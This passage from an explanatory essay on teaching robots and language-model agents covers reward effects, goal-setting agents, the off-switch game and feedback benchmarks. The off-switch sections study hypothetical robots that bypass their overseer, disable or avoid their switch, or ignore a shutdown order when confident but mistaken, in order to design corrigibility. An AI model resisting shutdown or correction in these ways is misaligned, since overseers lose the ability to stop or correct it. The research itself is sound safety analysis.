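Pea argues that support counts as scaffolding only if it is gradually withdrawn, a process known as fading. But some support should be permanent. Nobody expects an accountant to give up spreadsheets, and a household robot can do its job properly while always looking up oven temperatures. The designer has to decide in advance which skills the agent must eventually manage alone.

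Parents often reduce their help gradually without planning to. Stone describes a 1984 study that followed 17 mothers and infants through games such as rolling a ball. At first the mothers held out their hands to show they were ready, and the infants were more likely to roll the ball when their mothers did this. The mothers did it less as the infants improved. The infants also showed skills in these games at least a month before they showed them in less supportive settings, so infants can succeed with help well before they can succeed without it.

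Assisted performance is therefore a poor measure of learning. Pea gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. A robot could likewise appear to know which block comes next when it has only learned to reach for whatever the woman is looking at. It would start making mistakes when she looked away from the blocks.

A tutor can detect dependence on help by comparing results with and without it. Suppose a robot builds a tower 90% of the time with hints and 20% without. If a month later the figures are 95% and 25%, the robot has mostly learned to use hints. If the second figure is instead 80%, it has learned to build towers. A tutor who records only the results with hints can't distinguish these outcomes. Developers of language models face the same risk if they train with hints and don't also measure performance without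 them.

A tutor can check whether the robot can manage alone by occasionally leaving out the help, even while the robot still needs it. A few successes aren't enough evidence, because a robot that still fails half the time has a 1/8 chance of succeeding in three unaided attempts out of three, but only about a 5% chance of succeeding in eight or more out of ten. The tests should also vary the blocks and the tutor's position, in case the robot has picked up an unintended cue.

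Letting the robot ask for help, as the Woods' program let its learners do, saves the tutor from guessing when to step in. The woman should still watch some of the towers it builds without asking. Wood found that children who know less tend to be less likely to seek help when they are in trouble and less able to use it when they get it. A robot could easily have the same weakness, because one that wrongly believes it knows how to stack blocks has no reason to ask.

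## Weighing the tutor's goals against the agent's own

A tutor who has chosen a task of the right difficulty still has to get the pupil to do it. A three-year-old with a pile of blocks usually has plans for them already. Similarly, an autotelic robot, which sets its own goals, may be halfway through another arrangement when its tutor asks for a tower of four. Its designers have to decide how much weight to give the tutor's goal relative to the robot's own. Studies of children help explain how learners can come to adopt a tutor's goals, but offer little guidance on whose goal should take priority.

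### Keeping a child on the task

The tutor in the wooden-pyramid study had to interest the child, keep it on course and control its frustration. Sigaud and colleagues note that all three tasks served to keep the child working on the tutor's goal instead of its own.

This works best with a child who already has some interest in the materials. The children in the pyramid study played freely for a short time before the tutoring began. Sigaud and colleagues also cite an experiment in which children who handled a toy before anyone showed them what to do developed their own interests, which a tutor could then steer.

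A robot can give up on a task that is too hard, even though it doesn't get upset. Many autotelic agents choose the goals on which they are improving fastest. If such a robot fails to build a four-level tower every time it tries, it makes no measurable progress and soon switches to another goal. The tutor can keep the robot working on the tower by making the task easier until the robot starts to improve, for example by building the first two levels herself.

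### What a promised reward does to a child's interest

A tutor can recruit a child by offering a reward, but this can reduce the child's own interest in the activity. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied preschoolers who liked drawing. Some drew in order to get a promised reward, some got a reward they hadn't expected, and some got nothing. When the children were later free to choose an activity, those who had been promised a reward spent about half as much time drawing as the others. The unexpected reward didn't reduce drawing, so the drop came from drawing for the sake of a reward, not from receiving one. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, on the theory that the children came to see the reward as their reason for drawing.

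*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of this kind. The main measure was whether people kept doing an interesting activity once they were free to stop. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between people who got a reward and people who didn't.

| Reward | Effect on later interest |
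|---|---|
| Promised for doing the activity | −0.40 |
| Promised for completing it | −0.36 |
| Promised for doing it well | −0.28 |
| Promised regardless of the activity | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Unexpected | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Praise, college students | 0.43 |
| Praise, children | 0.11 (not significant) |

A difference of 0.40 means that, about 61% of the time, someone who got no reward would show more interest than someone who got one. Rewards for just doing the activity reduced children's interest about twice as much as students'. The largest drop, 0.88, came when people could see that they had earned less than the full reward. The bad news about their performance may have caused much of that drop, because the reward made no further difference in three studies where both the rewarded and unrewarded groups heard they had done badly.

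Deci and colleagues explain the pattern by how people interpret a reward. People lose interest in an activity if they feel the reward is controlling them, and may gain interest if they take it as a sign that they are good at the activity. People usually take praise as a sign of competence, but it can also feel like pressure. In one study, people who were told "Excellent, you should keep up the good work" were less interested afterward than people who were told only how well they had done.

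Critics thought the danger was exaggerated. *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996) drew on about 100 studies and concluded that rewards do harm only under narrow conditions that are easy to avoid. The two sides disagreed more in their conclusions than in their results. Cameron and Pierce had also found that tangible rewards, such as money or prizes, reduced later interest, by 0.21 across 43 studies, compared with 0.34 across the 92 in the later analysis. Deci and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their critics including dull tasks, in which people had little interest to lose. *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Deci, Ryan and Koestner, 2001) continued the argument in reply to a further comment by Cameron.

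All these experiments date from before psychologists began registering their plans in advance. A finding about contingent tutoring from the same decade also looked secure until researchers repeated the experiment with 285 children. The overjustification effect is probably real, because so many studies found it, but it may be smaller than the averages suggest. The rewards also hardly changed how interesting people said the activities were.

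### Why a robot doesn't lose interest in the same way

In standard reinforcement learning, a reward from the tutor and a reward the agent gives itself simply add up:

total reward = own reward + tutor's reward

Suppose a robot gives itself 3 points for an hour of building towers and 2 for an hour of sorting jar lids. The woman adds 4 points for sorting, bringing it to 6, so the robot sorts. When she stops adding points, sorting is worth 2 again and the robot goes back to towers. If it learns these values by trial and error, it will keep sorting until its estimate for sorting falls below 3. In older experiments on reward, behaviour also returned to its earlier level once the rewards stopped. The children who had been promised a reward fell below that level, and adding the woman's points to the robot's own would not produce such a drop.

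A designer could add such an effect but would have little reason to. Something that looks like it can still arise from the way an agent picks its goals. DECSTR, a simulated block-stacking agent, sorts its goals into groups and chooses each group in proportion to

(1 − C) · |LP|

where C is its recent success rate and LP, for "learning progress", is the change in that rate. If a robot using this rule has improved at sorting lids from 30% to 50%, sorting gets a weight of 0.5 · 0.2, or 0.1. After a week of paid practice it might have gone from 97% to 98%, which gives a weight of 0.0002. The woman stops paying and the robot hardly ever sorts lids again. She might conclude that the payment spoiled its interest, when it has merely finished learning. The bars around LP mean that a fall in performance counts as much as a rise, so the robot will return to lids if it starts to forget how to sort them.

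An agent built on a language model might behave more like the children. If its notes record that it sorted lids because the user was paying, it could later infer that lids aren't worth sorting without pay. This is speculation, but psychologists attribute the same inference to the children.

For most robots, the greater risk is that the tutor's reward will outweigh their own goals. If sorting lids earns 6 points and building towers earns 3, the robot will sort lids all day and never practise building towers. This is another reason to treat praise as information about what the tutor wants instead of adding it to the robot's total reward.

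### How much steering helps children

Guided play avoids much of this problem, since the adult influences what the child does without taking over the child's reasons for doing it. The evidence for it is more modest than the belief, cited by Sigaud and colleagues, that it is the most efficient way for children to learn. Skene and colleagues reviewed 39 studies in 2022 and could pool 17 of them. Children did better with guided play than with direct instruction in early maths (by 0.24 standard deviations), knowledge of shapes (0.63) and switching between tasks (0.40). They also did better than with free play in spatial vocabulary (0.93). The review detected no difference on the other main outcomes.

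Guided play therefore seems to be a good way to teach some things, especially shapes, and no worse than the alternatives for many others. Sigaud and colleagues see a parallel in *Help Me Explore*, where the simulated agent learned best when a tutor set the goals in a moderate share of episodes. The parallel is loose, because in guided play the adult and child influence the same activity at the same time, whereas the simulated agent alternated between pursuing the tutor's goals and pursuing its own.

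### Turning descriptions into goals

A tutor can also influence an agent's goals without giving it instructions. Parents often describe what a child has just done. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent called IMAGINE that learns from such descriptions. It controls a hand in a flat simulated world, where each scene contains three objects, such as a cactus, a dog and a sofa. It can move around, grasp things, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water. Plants grow only with water.

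Training works as follows:

1. The agent picks a goal in the form of a sentence, and a simulated tutor sets out the objects it needs along with some distractions.
2. The agent acts, and the tutor describes what it achieved, for example "grasp red cat".
3. The agent adds each new description to its list of goals.
4. It uses the descriptions to train a reward function, which judges whether a scene matches a sentence.
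5. It practises its goals and uses this function to reward itself.

The tutor describes some outcomes and not others, which determines which ones the agent learns to recognise and pursue. The tutor never tells the agent what to do or rewards it.

IMAGINE also invents goals. If two sentences differ by only one word, it treats those words as interchangeable. It learns from "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" that "grow" can replace "grasp", and so turns a description like "grasp green tree" into the new goal "grow green tree". The tutor never mentions growing plants. At first the agent brings plants food and water equally often, as it would for animals. Its reward function counts the goal as achieved only when the agent has brought water, so the agent gradually learns to bring water more often.

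Agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time on goals the tutor had never described, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. Only about 45% of the invented goals were achievable. For instance, the agent tried to feed the furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child feeding a doll. When they made the invented goals less realistic, the agents still explored more but no longer did significantly better on the goals the tutor hadn't described. The benefit also depended on a policy that processed each object separately. With a policy that took in the whole scene at once, success was about 15% with or without invented goals.

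The timing of the descriptions mattered too. An inventive agent whose tutor was present in a random 10% of episodes did about as well as an uninventive one whose tutor was always there. The inventive agent did better still when the tutor was present only for the first 10% of training. This is encouraging for owners who are willing to talk to a new robot at first but not indefinitely. However, the simulated tutor was always accurate, and its sentences followed a fixed pattern.

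### One sentence, many arrangements

DECSTR, the agent in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020), learns skills before language, as infants do. It represents its three blocks the same way GANGSTR, the agent in *Help Me Explore*, represents its five. It first learns by itself to build all 35 physically possible arrangements, though a simulated tutor sometimes starts it off with blocks already stacked.

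The tutor then describes changes that the agent has made, using a set of 102 sentences such as "get red above green". From 5,000 examples, the agent learns to generate arrangements that fit a sentence, given the blocks' starting positions. On average, about 17 arrangements fit, and the examples show only about three of them, but the agent finds at least 90% of them all. When it gets an instruction, it picks one of these arrangements as its goal. If it fails, it can pick another.

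DECSTR carried out 89% of instructions on the first attempt and 99% within five. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of failure, five failures in a row would almost never happen, so the agent must have been stuck in the remaining 1% of cases. A comparison agent that went straight from sentences to movements managed 76%. It never learned to stack, and further attempts didn't help. DECSTR could also combine instructions by comparing their sets of arrangements. For "red above green and blue close to red", it looked for arrangements in both sets. It got 74% of these combinations right on the first attempt and 94% within five.

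Representing an instruction as a set of suitable arrangements leaves the agent some freedom. If the woman asks for the red block next to the green one, the robot can choose the arrangement it would learn most from, so her goal and its own need not conflict. But if she has just built a pyramid, the robot could take it apart to put red beside green, which she would hate even though it is exactly what she asked for. The agent needs to be able to tell which parts of the scene she would want it to leave alone.

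Later agents use language models to propose goals. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft that used GPT-4 to choose its next task based on its surroundings and possessions. Because language models learn from text which actions make sense, they should propose fewer absurd goals, such as feeding a sofa, than IMAGINE's word-swapping does. But they learn what is worth doing from the writing of millions of strangers, not from the household where the robot works, so the tutor still has to explain what matters there.

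### Making a tutor's guidance one's own

Vygotsky believed that children's higher mental abilities begin as exchanges with other people. As Sigaud and colleagues summarise his account, parents describe what a child is doing, direct its attention, encourage it and break tasks into parts. The child later does this for itself, first by talking aloud and then in silent thought. Children talk to themselves more when a task is hard, and they use this speech to plan. In this account, internalising the parents' guidance changes how children control their behaviour as well as what they want.

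The agents reproduce only part of this. GANGSTR stores a tutor's suggestions and returns to them when alone. IMAGINE goes further and makes new goals from the tutor's words. But neither agent takes over the tutor's other jobs, such as noticing that its own attention has wandered or telling itself to start with the wide block. An agent built on a language model can write itself such advice, as the agents on the simulated island did. Since a wrong note can hold it back, it also needs a way to revise what it has internalised.

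### Follow, persist or ask

None of the three block and playground agents has to choose between its tutor's goal and its own. IMAGINE gets no instructions, DECSTR carries out every instruction it gets, and GANGSTR immediately pursues whatever its tutor suggests. Sigaud and colleagues list a way to arbitrate between the tutor's goals and the agent's own among the things still missing. They expect that setting this balance differently would give agents something like personalities, with some agents more teachable than others, just as some children are.

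The simplest rule is a fixed ratio, such as spending one episode in five on the tutor's goals. This works for practice, where the order of the goals hardly matters. But the ratio stays the same whatever the tutor wants and why. If she says "leave the oven alone", four times in five the robot will be pursuing its own goals, and the rule gives it no reason to obey her.

A learned weighting does take this into account. The robot could follow the tutor whenever

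w · (value of her goal) > value of its own goal

and adjust w according to how well her earlier suggestions turned out. Suppose it values her goal at 4 and its own at 3, and w starts at 1. If her suggestions lead to new skills, w rises and the robot follows her more readily. But her most important requests may be interruptions, which teach it nothing. If each one lowers w by 10%, then after three of them her goal counts for only 2.9, and the robot carries on with its own. An agent that learns from its own rewards how far to trust its tutor can therefore learn to ignore her when she tells it to stop. It could learn the weight from her approval instead, but then it might simply learn to please her.

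Under strict, or lexicographic, priority, the robot rules out everything that conflicts with the tutor's wishes, however rewarding, and uses its own goals only to choose among the remaining options. The drawback is that a passing remark counts as much as a serious instruction, and a talkative tutor would leave the robot no time to practise, as happened to GANGSTR under full-time tutoring.

The robot could also ask the woman. Answering takes some of her attention, so the robot needs to work out when an answer would be worth interrupting her. A well-known model of whether a machine would let people switch it off provides a way to calculate this.

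### The off-switch game

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give it a reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action with value U to a human, but isn't sure what U is. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

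Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead when the action is worth U to her. The formula compares waiting with the better of the other two options.

Suppose the robot wants to take the wide block from the bottom of yesterday's tower. If the woman has finished with that tower, a new one would be worth 4 to her. If she wants to keep it, taking the block would be worth −8 to her. The robot thinks there is a 25% chance that she wants to keep it. Acting at once is worth 0.75 · 4 − 0.25 · 8, or 1. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, she gains 4 when she has finished with the tower and loses nothing when she wants to keep it. Waiting is therefore worth 3 on average, so Δ is 2.

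Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her. The robot's goal is to do what is good for her, and her "no" is evidence that the action would be bad, so the robot doesn't need a separate rule telling it to obey. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but it would give the robot no information about the tower, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

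But people make mistakes. Suppose the woman answers wrongly with probability e, whether or not she wants to keep the tower. The table shows how large e can be before the robot does better by not asking.

| Robot's belief that she wants to keep the tower | Value of acting at once | Value of asking if she is never wrong | Asking is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 40% |
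| 5% | 3.40 | 3.80 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.88 | 3.96 | 2% |

As the robot becomes surer of her wishes, it tolerates fewer mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(she overrules the robot)

Here π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to what the action is worth to her. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision if it is unsure and she is responsive, and less if it has a firm opinion that she is likely to overrule. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

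Making the robot as unsure as possible would be a mistake. A robot that doubts everything asks about every block, and in simulations the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Excess doubt did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between being too certain to defer and too hesitant to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty alone isn't enough. A robot that thinks there is a 5% chance that the woman wants her tower is uncertain, but it will bypass her if it thinks she is wrong one time in ten.

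### When the robot is sure and wrong

A household robot will move down that table over months as it learns what the woman likes. If its beliefs are accurate, she loses little, since it stops asking only when it nearly always knows the answer. The danger is a robot that is confident but mistaken, which is the case an off switch is meant for.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection precise with an example of a programming error. A certain action is worth 2 to some people and −50 to others, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The robot is supposed to know these values, but in one robot out of ten, somebody has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes the action is worth 2 or +54. It doesn't know that its formula could be wrong. When the human tells it to shut down, it treats the order as evidence about which kind of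 person she is, and it carries on because it thinks the action is good for both kinds. In 5% of cases, the robot has this error and the action is actually worth −50. These cases lower the average outcome by 2.5 points, which is more than all the good outcomes can make up.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this robot, because the robot is uncertain about what the person wants but not about whether its own description of the possibilities is correct. Errors can also be less crude than a wrong sign. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call three standard models of human choice misspecified, since people's behaviour is far more complicated than any of them. One of the three is the noisy-rational formula that many of the learners in earlier sections use.

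Accurate beliefs don't guarantee deference either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that if the robot can learn about the woman's wishes in some other way, it may do best to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. The robot may also know something she doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist being switched off. If the robot has seen that yesterday's tower is about to fall on the cat, it may expect her to say no only because she hasn't seen this.

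### Protecting the switch

Carey's own remedy is to hard-code the robot to switch off when told to, whatever it believes. This raises the average result in his example to 0.9, because the human can order the safe alternative and shut down any robot that disobeys. The designers then have to verify one small piece of code instead of all the robot's beliefs.

This fails if the robot can avoid situations where someone could press the button. Carey tried rewarding it for being switched off. With a large reward, even the robots without the error switched themselves off and did nothing useful. When the reward equaled what the robot expected to lose, the result depended on small differences. The robot accepted shutdown if avoiding the button left it slightly worse off, and avoided the button if doing so brought a slight gain, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

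Strict priority is meant to remove this dependence on small amounts. *The Oversight Game* describes a lexicographic approach from 2025 that doesn't require the agent to be unsure of people's preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of separate values is enough to guarantee corrigibility, a readiness to let people correct or stop the agent. The proof covers a one-round version of the game in which the human and the machine may know different things. Under one of the paper's definitions, the switch works only if the agent ends up off when it waits and the human says "off", which addresses the robot that leaves its button in place but disconnected. Someone still has to build an agent with these values, and the proof can't establish that a particular agent has them.

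Another reply relies on training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano the argument that if developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, the agent may settle into corrigible behaviour and stay there, without needing exactly the right uncertainty. But whether training achieves this depends on the particular agent and can't be determined from a theoretical game. The 2026 result on pragmatic robots helps in a more limited way, by showing that in some assistance games a person can redirect a robot even if its model of her is wrong.

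Given these objections, a designer shouldn't rely on uncertainty alone to keep a robot under control, though uncertainty is still a good guide to when the robot should ask. Different kinds of request suit different rules. "Stop" and "leave that alone" should have strict priority, in code that learning can't change. Suggestions can be weighed against the robot's own goals using a learned weight, and a ratio can reserve some time for the robot's own practice so that a talkative tutor doesn't take up all of it.

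Giving priority to "stop" does little harm in most cases, because an agent that obeys a mistaken "stop" loses only a few minutes of practice. But a robot holding a pan of hot oil can't safely cut the power to its arm, so its designers have to decide for each task what stopping means.

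## Testing whether an agent is teachable

A robot that builds whatever its tutor asks for may have learned nothing from her. She may be doing all the thinking, or the robot may have improved through practice it would have done anyway. Anyone judging whether an agent is teachable therefore needs to know what it could do before the lessons, how much the tutor added, and what it can still do without her.

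### Nineteen properties

The checklist by Sigaud and colleagues has 19 properties in five groups. The table shows how many of the properties each kind of agent fully met, in the researchers' judgement.

| Group of properties | Interactive learners | Agents that reason about a tutor | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR with its tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets its own goals, keeps learning, needs few examples, builds on simpler skills (4) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
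| Responds to social signals, learns language well, recognises teaching, learns by watching (4) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Models the tutor, internalises guidance, interprets signals pragmatically (3) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Benefits from a tutor who motivates it, adjusts difficulty, demonstrates clearly and tracks what it knows (4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Learns from a tutor's words and actions, and reveals its own understanding through both (4) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
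| Total (19) | 5 | 13 | 5 | 4 | 11 |

Autotelic agents that learn alone met three of the four properties in the top row, and the social properties didn't apply to them.

The scores come from reading papers, not from a common test, so they are open to dispute. For example, Sigaud and colleagues write that GANGSTR responds to a tutor who acts on the task itself, but they mark this property as missing in their table.

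None of these agents was proficient at learning language, and an agent that combined all their strengths would have lacked this one property. Language-model agents now clearly have it. They would also score differently on some other items, though less decisively. One item on the checklist is whether a learner tells its tutor what it doesn't understand. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model partly on examples of useful questions. The model became more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete.

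There is also some evidence of internalisation. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict its teacher's criticism, and it became better at correcting its own mistakes without a teacher. Pragmatic interpretation was less reliable. The paper describes a user adding "be concise" after two leading models had each written a long explanation. One model shortened its explanation, while the other left its explanation unchanged and promised to keep its replies short from then on.

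### What to measure

A tester needs measurements as well as a checklist, because a checklist doesn't show how well an agent learns. The first is goal inference accuracy, the share of lessons after which the agent correctly identifies the tutor's goal. To measure it, the tester can have the robot choose a picture of the arrangement the tutor wants before it touches a block. The second is how often the robot reaches a goal once it is pursuing the right one. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues multiplied the two to estimate how often their simulated learner would understand a demonstration and then carry it out. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the result was 0.15 for the literal learner with a naive tutor and 0.62 for the pragmatic learner with a pedagogical tutor.

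Success at reaching goals can hide a failure to understand the tutor. With added training that directly copied the tutor's movements, the learner could reach 52.5% of the goals but correctly inferred only 2.3% from demonstrations, no better than guessing among the 35 goals.

Multiplying the two measures assumes that the goals an agent infers are no easier or harder to reach than the others. If it infers half of the goals and can reach 80% of them, the product is 0.4, but the true share could be from 0.3 to 0.5. Counting how often the agent both infers a goal and reaches it is safer.

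Improvement per teaching signal shows how efficiently an agent learns:

improvement per signal = (score with teaching − score after equal practice alone) / number of signals

Suppose 200 corrections raise a robot's success rate from 30% to 80%, and the same amount of practice without corrections would have raised it to 40%. The corrections then added 40 percentage points, or 0.2 points each on average. Including the 10 points from practice would overstate the average as 0.25.

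Without this comparison, retrying can look like learning. A model with an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt will solve 89% of problems within ten attempts, even if it ignores its teacher. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a large model fixed 70% of flawed replies without seeing the user's feedback and 89% with it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

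Transfer is performance on goals the tutor never taught. *Decision Context* (2026) describes a benchmark of 71 scenarios in which an agent receives corrections to its work on one company and must then apply them to another. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) taught models a calculation and tested them on new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new cases after seeing the answer, an explanation and working code, but only 6% after seeing the answer alone. Running supplied code on new numbers is fairly weak transfer, so a tester should also include tasks that need a different program.

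Testing whether a correction helps with later tasks requires a comparison with an agent that starts fresh. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) gave an agent the full record of an earlier task, ending either in failure or in a successful correction. In one set of 100 insurance and consulting tasks, the agent succeeded 23% of the time with the record of the failure, 67% with the corrected record, and 42% with no record. The corrected record therefore improved on a fresh start by 25 points. The other 19 points of the gap between the two records came from the harm done by the record of the failure. In banking, law and other consulting tasks, the corrected record brought no clear benefit.

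The last measure is performance after the tutor leaves, which is also the first of the tests below.

### Learning from feedback in a conversation

Several benchmarks measure how much language models improve when a teacher who knows the answer comments on their attempts. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and the models then levelled off below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback. On a hard mathematics competition, even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short. When the strongest model kept failing, it was usually because it hadn't used clear, correct feedback.

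The study also included a control in which the teacher told the model only that its answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the competition problems with detailed comments, 26.7 percentage points more than in the control.

Klissarov and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. In one exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept repeating a wrong answer despite precise corrections. They then trained Flash on conversations about mathematics with a teacher that could see the solutions. It nearly caught up with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard mathematics, and its average score on three other kinds of problem rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Training on single answers did not improve its performance on those other problems. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability, but testers can still use the methods.

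### Five changes to the test

An agent's score with a helpful, familiar tutor is only a starting point. The tester should then change one thing at a time.

| Change | What a drop in performance suggests |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the tutor | The agent was relying on her help |
| Swap the tutor | It had adapted to one tutor's habits |
| Make the tutor wrong | It obeys without checking |
| Replace a simulated tutor with untrained people | It can learn only from tidy, predictable teaching |
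| Give the same information without the social signal | It was responding to being taught, as well as to the information |

Cheng and colleagues tested how models perform as help is withdrawn. The models had to solve mystery stories by asking up to 20 questions about each. They got hints, which shrank over the series until the seventh story had none. After each story, the model saw the solution and could learn to ask better questions. Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 86 points out of 100 on the first story and 37 on the last.

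Much of that drop is unsurprising, because a hint reveals part of the story. The fairer comparison is with the same model's score on the last story when it had not seen the other six. That score was 24.5, so experience added 12.6 points. The other four models showed no reliable gain.

The results of swapping the tutor are harder to interpret, since the new tutor may teach worse. Cook and colleagues found that a student model learned more when a stronger model taught it during the test, while the strength of the teacher it had trained with mattered much less. A tester should therefore try each tutor with several agents. If all the agents do worse with the new tutor, the new tutor's teaching is probably the cause.

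### When the tutor is wrong

The teachers in these conversation benchmarks know the right answer, so an agent that always gives way would do well. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that learning to accept feedback might also encourage sycophancy. To detect this, the tutor can mix in some wrong corrections on points that the agent could check, such as whether a tower will stand. A simple measure is

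discernment = share of right corrections accepted − share of wrong corrections accepted

An agent's score is the percentage of right corrections it accepts minus the percentage of wrong ones it accepts. An agent that accepts 95% of right corrections and 90% of wrong ones scores 5 points, while one that accepts 80% of right corrections and 20% of wrong ones scores 60. An agent can't pass by ignoring its tutor, because it would score 0. Recent models often recognise when someone is testing them, so the wrong corrections should appear unannounced during ordinary work.

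Highly uncertain advice can be worse than none. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), an agent without advice earned a total reward of 698. With a simulated adviser who advised on a fifth of the possible situations, it earned 9,915 when the advice was fully certain, but 524 when the uncertainty was set to 0.8.

An agent can also make mistakes by applying a correct lesson to a task it doesn't fit. In one of Zhang and Lin's cases, the agent's record described full-year discounting of future payments as approved by the user, but the new request explicitly asked for mid-year discounting. The agent calculated both and chose the full-year version, although it had done the task correctly without the record. The test should include some tasks where following an earlier lesson would be a mistake.

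### Real people and simulated ones

Most experiments use simulated tutors because real ones are slow and expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real ones in customer service, where users explain what they want and may object when the agent gets it wrong. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to be more polite, give more details at once and complain less. Prompting one simulator to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall.

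In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that played the user could shift an agent's success rate by about nine percentage points. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a gap that a test with one simulated user would miss.

These users weren't trying to teach the agent anything lasting. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to tutoring, with eight people correcting simulated robot arms. The people tended to wait until the robot had stopped making progress, whereas some simulated tutors step in whenever it makes a poor move. The people's corrections were also often poor. When the researchers built a simulated tutor with these habits, tests with it ranked six learning methods in the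 same order as tests with people. But they had tuned the tutor on data from real people and compared only six methods, so the result needs repeating with new users and tasks.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For a household robot, the testers should include people like those who will live with it, and nobody should coach them first.

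### The same information without the lesson

A tester can check whether a robot responds to the act of teaching by showing it the same hand movements with and without eye contact. The experiment with the squeaking toy similarly compared a lesson with an apparent accident. If the robot behaves the same way both times, it is treating the lesson as ordinary data. It may still learn well, as literal learners do, but its makers shouldn't claim that it recognises teaching.

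This kind of comparison can reveal that a language model performs worse in conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's reply in a long conversation with its reply to an equivalent single message. Cook and colleagues report that Gemma 3 12B solved 92% of a set of mathematics problems when it saw each one in full, but 62.7% when the user revealed them piece by piece. After training with a teacher, it solved 69.9% of the problems revealed piece by piece.

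### How long the lesson lasts

A language model follows a correction by processing the earlier messages in the conversation, so the lesson is lost once those messages are gone, whereas changes to its weights carry over to later conversations. Klissarov and colleagues trained a model to use feedback better, but anything a teacher then explains to it still lasts only for the conversation. They describe making such lessons permanent as an unsolved problem.

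An agent can save lessons from feedback as notes, without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 1.6 times as often with this kind of memory as when it discarded its feedback. An agent can also store lessons in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), adapters trained on easy tasks raised an agent's success rate on harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%.

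A tester can find out where a lesson is stored by repeating the test in a new conversation, first with the agent's notes and then without them. If the agent succeeds only in the original conversation, the lesson lasted only for that conversation. If it succeeds in the new one only with the notes, the lesson is stored in the notes. If it succeeds without the notes, and couldn't before the teaching, its weights or adapters have changed.

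Each of these can be useful, but "learns from feedback" could describe any of them, so a test result means little unless the tester says which one they measured.

### Two robots with similar averages

Suppose two robots each receive 200 corrections and then build 1,000 towers in a test. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Towers | Either robot before teaching | Robot A | Robot B |
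|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor present and right | 800 | 30% | 95% | 80% |
| Tutor present but wrong | 100 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Tutor absent | 100 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
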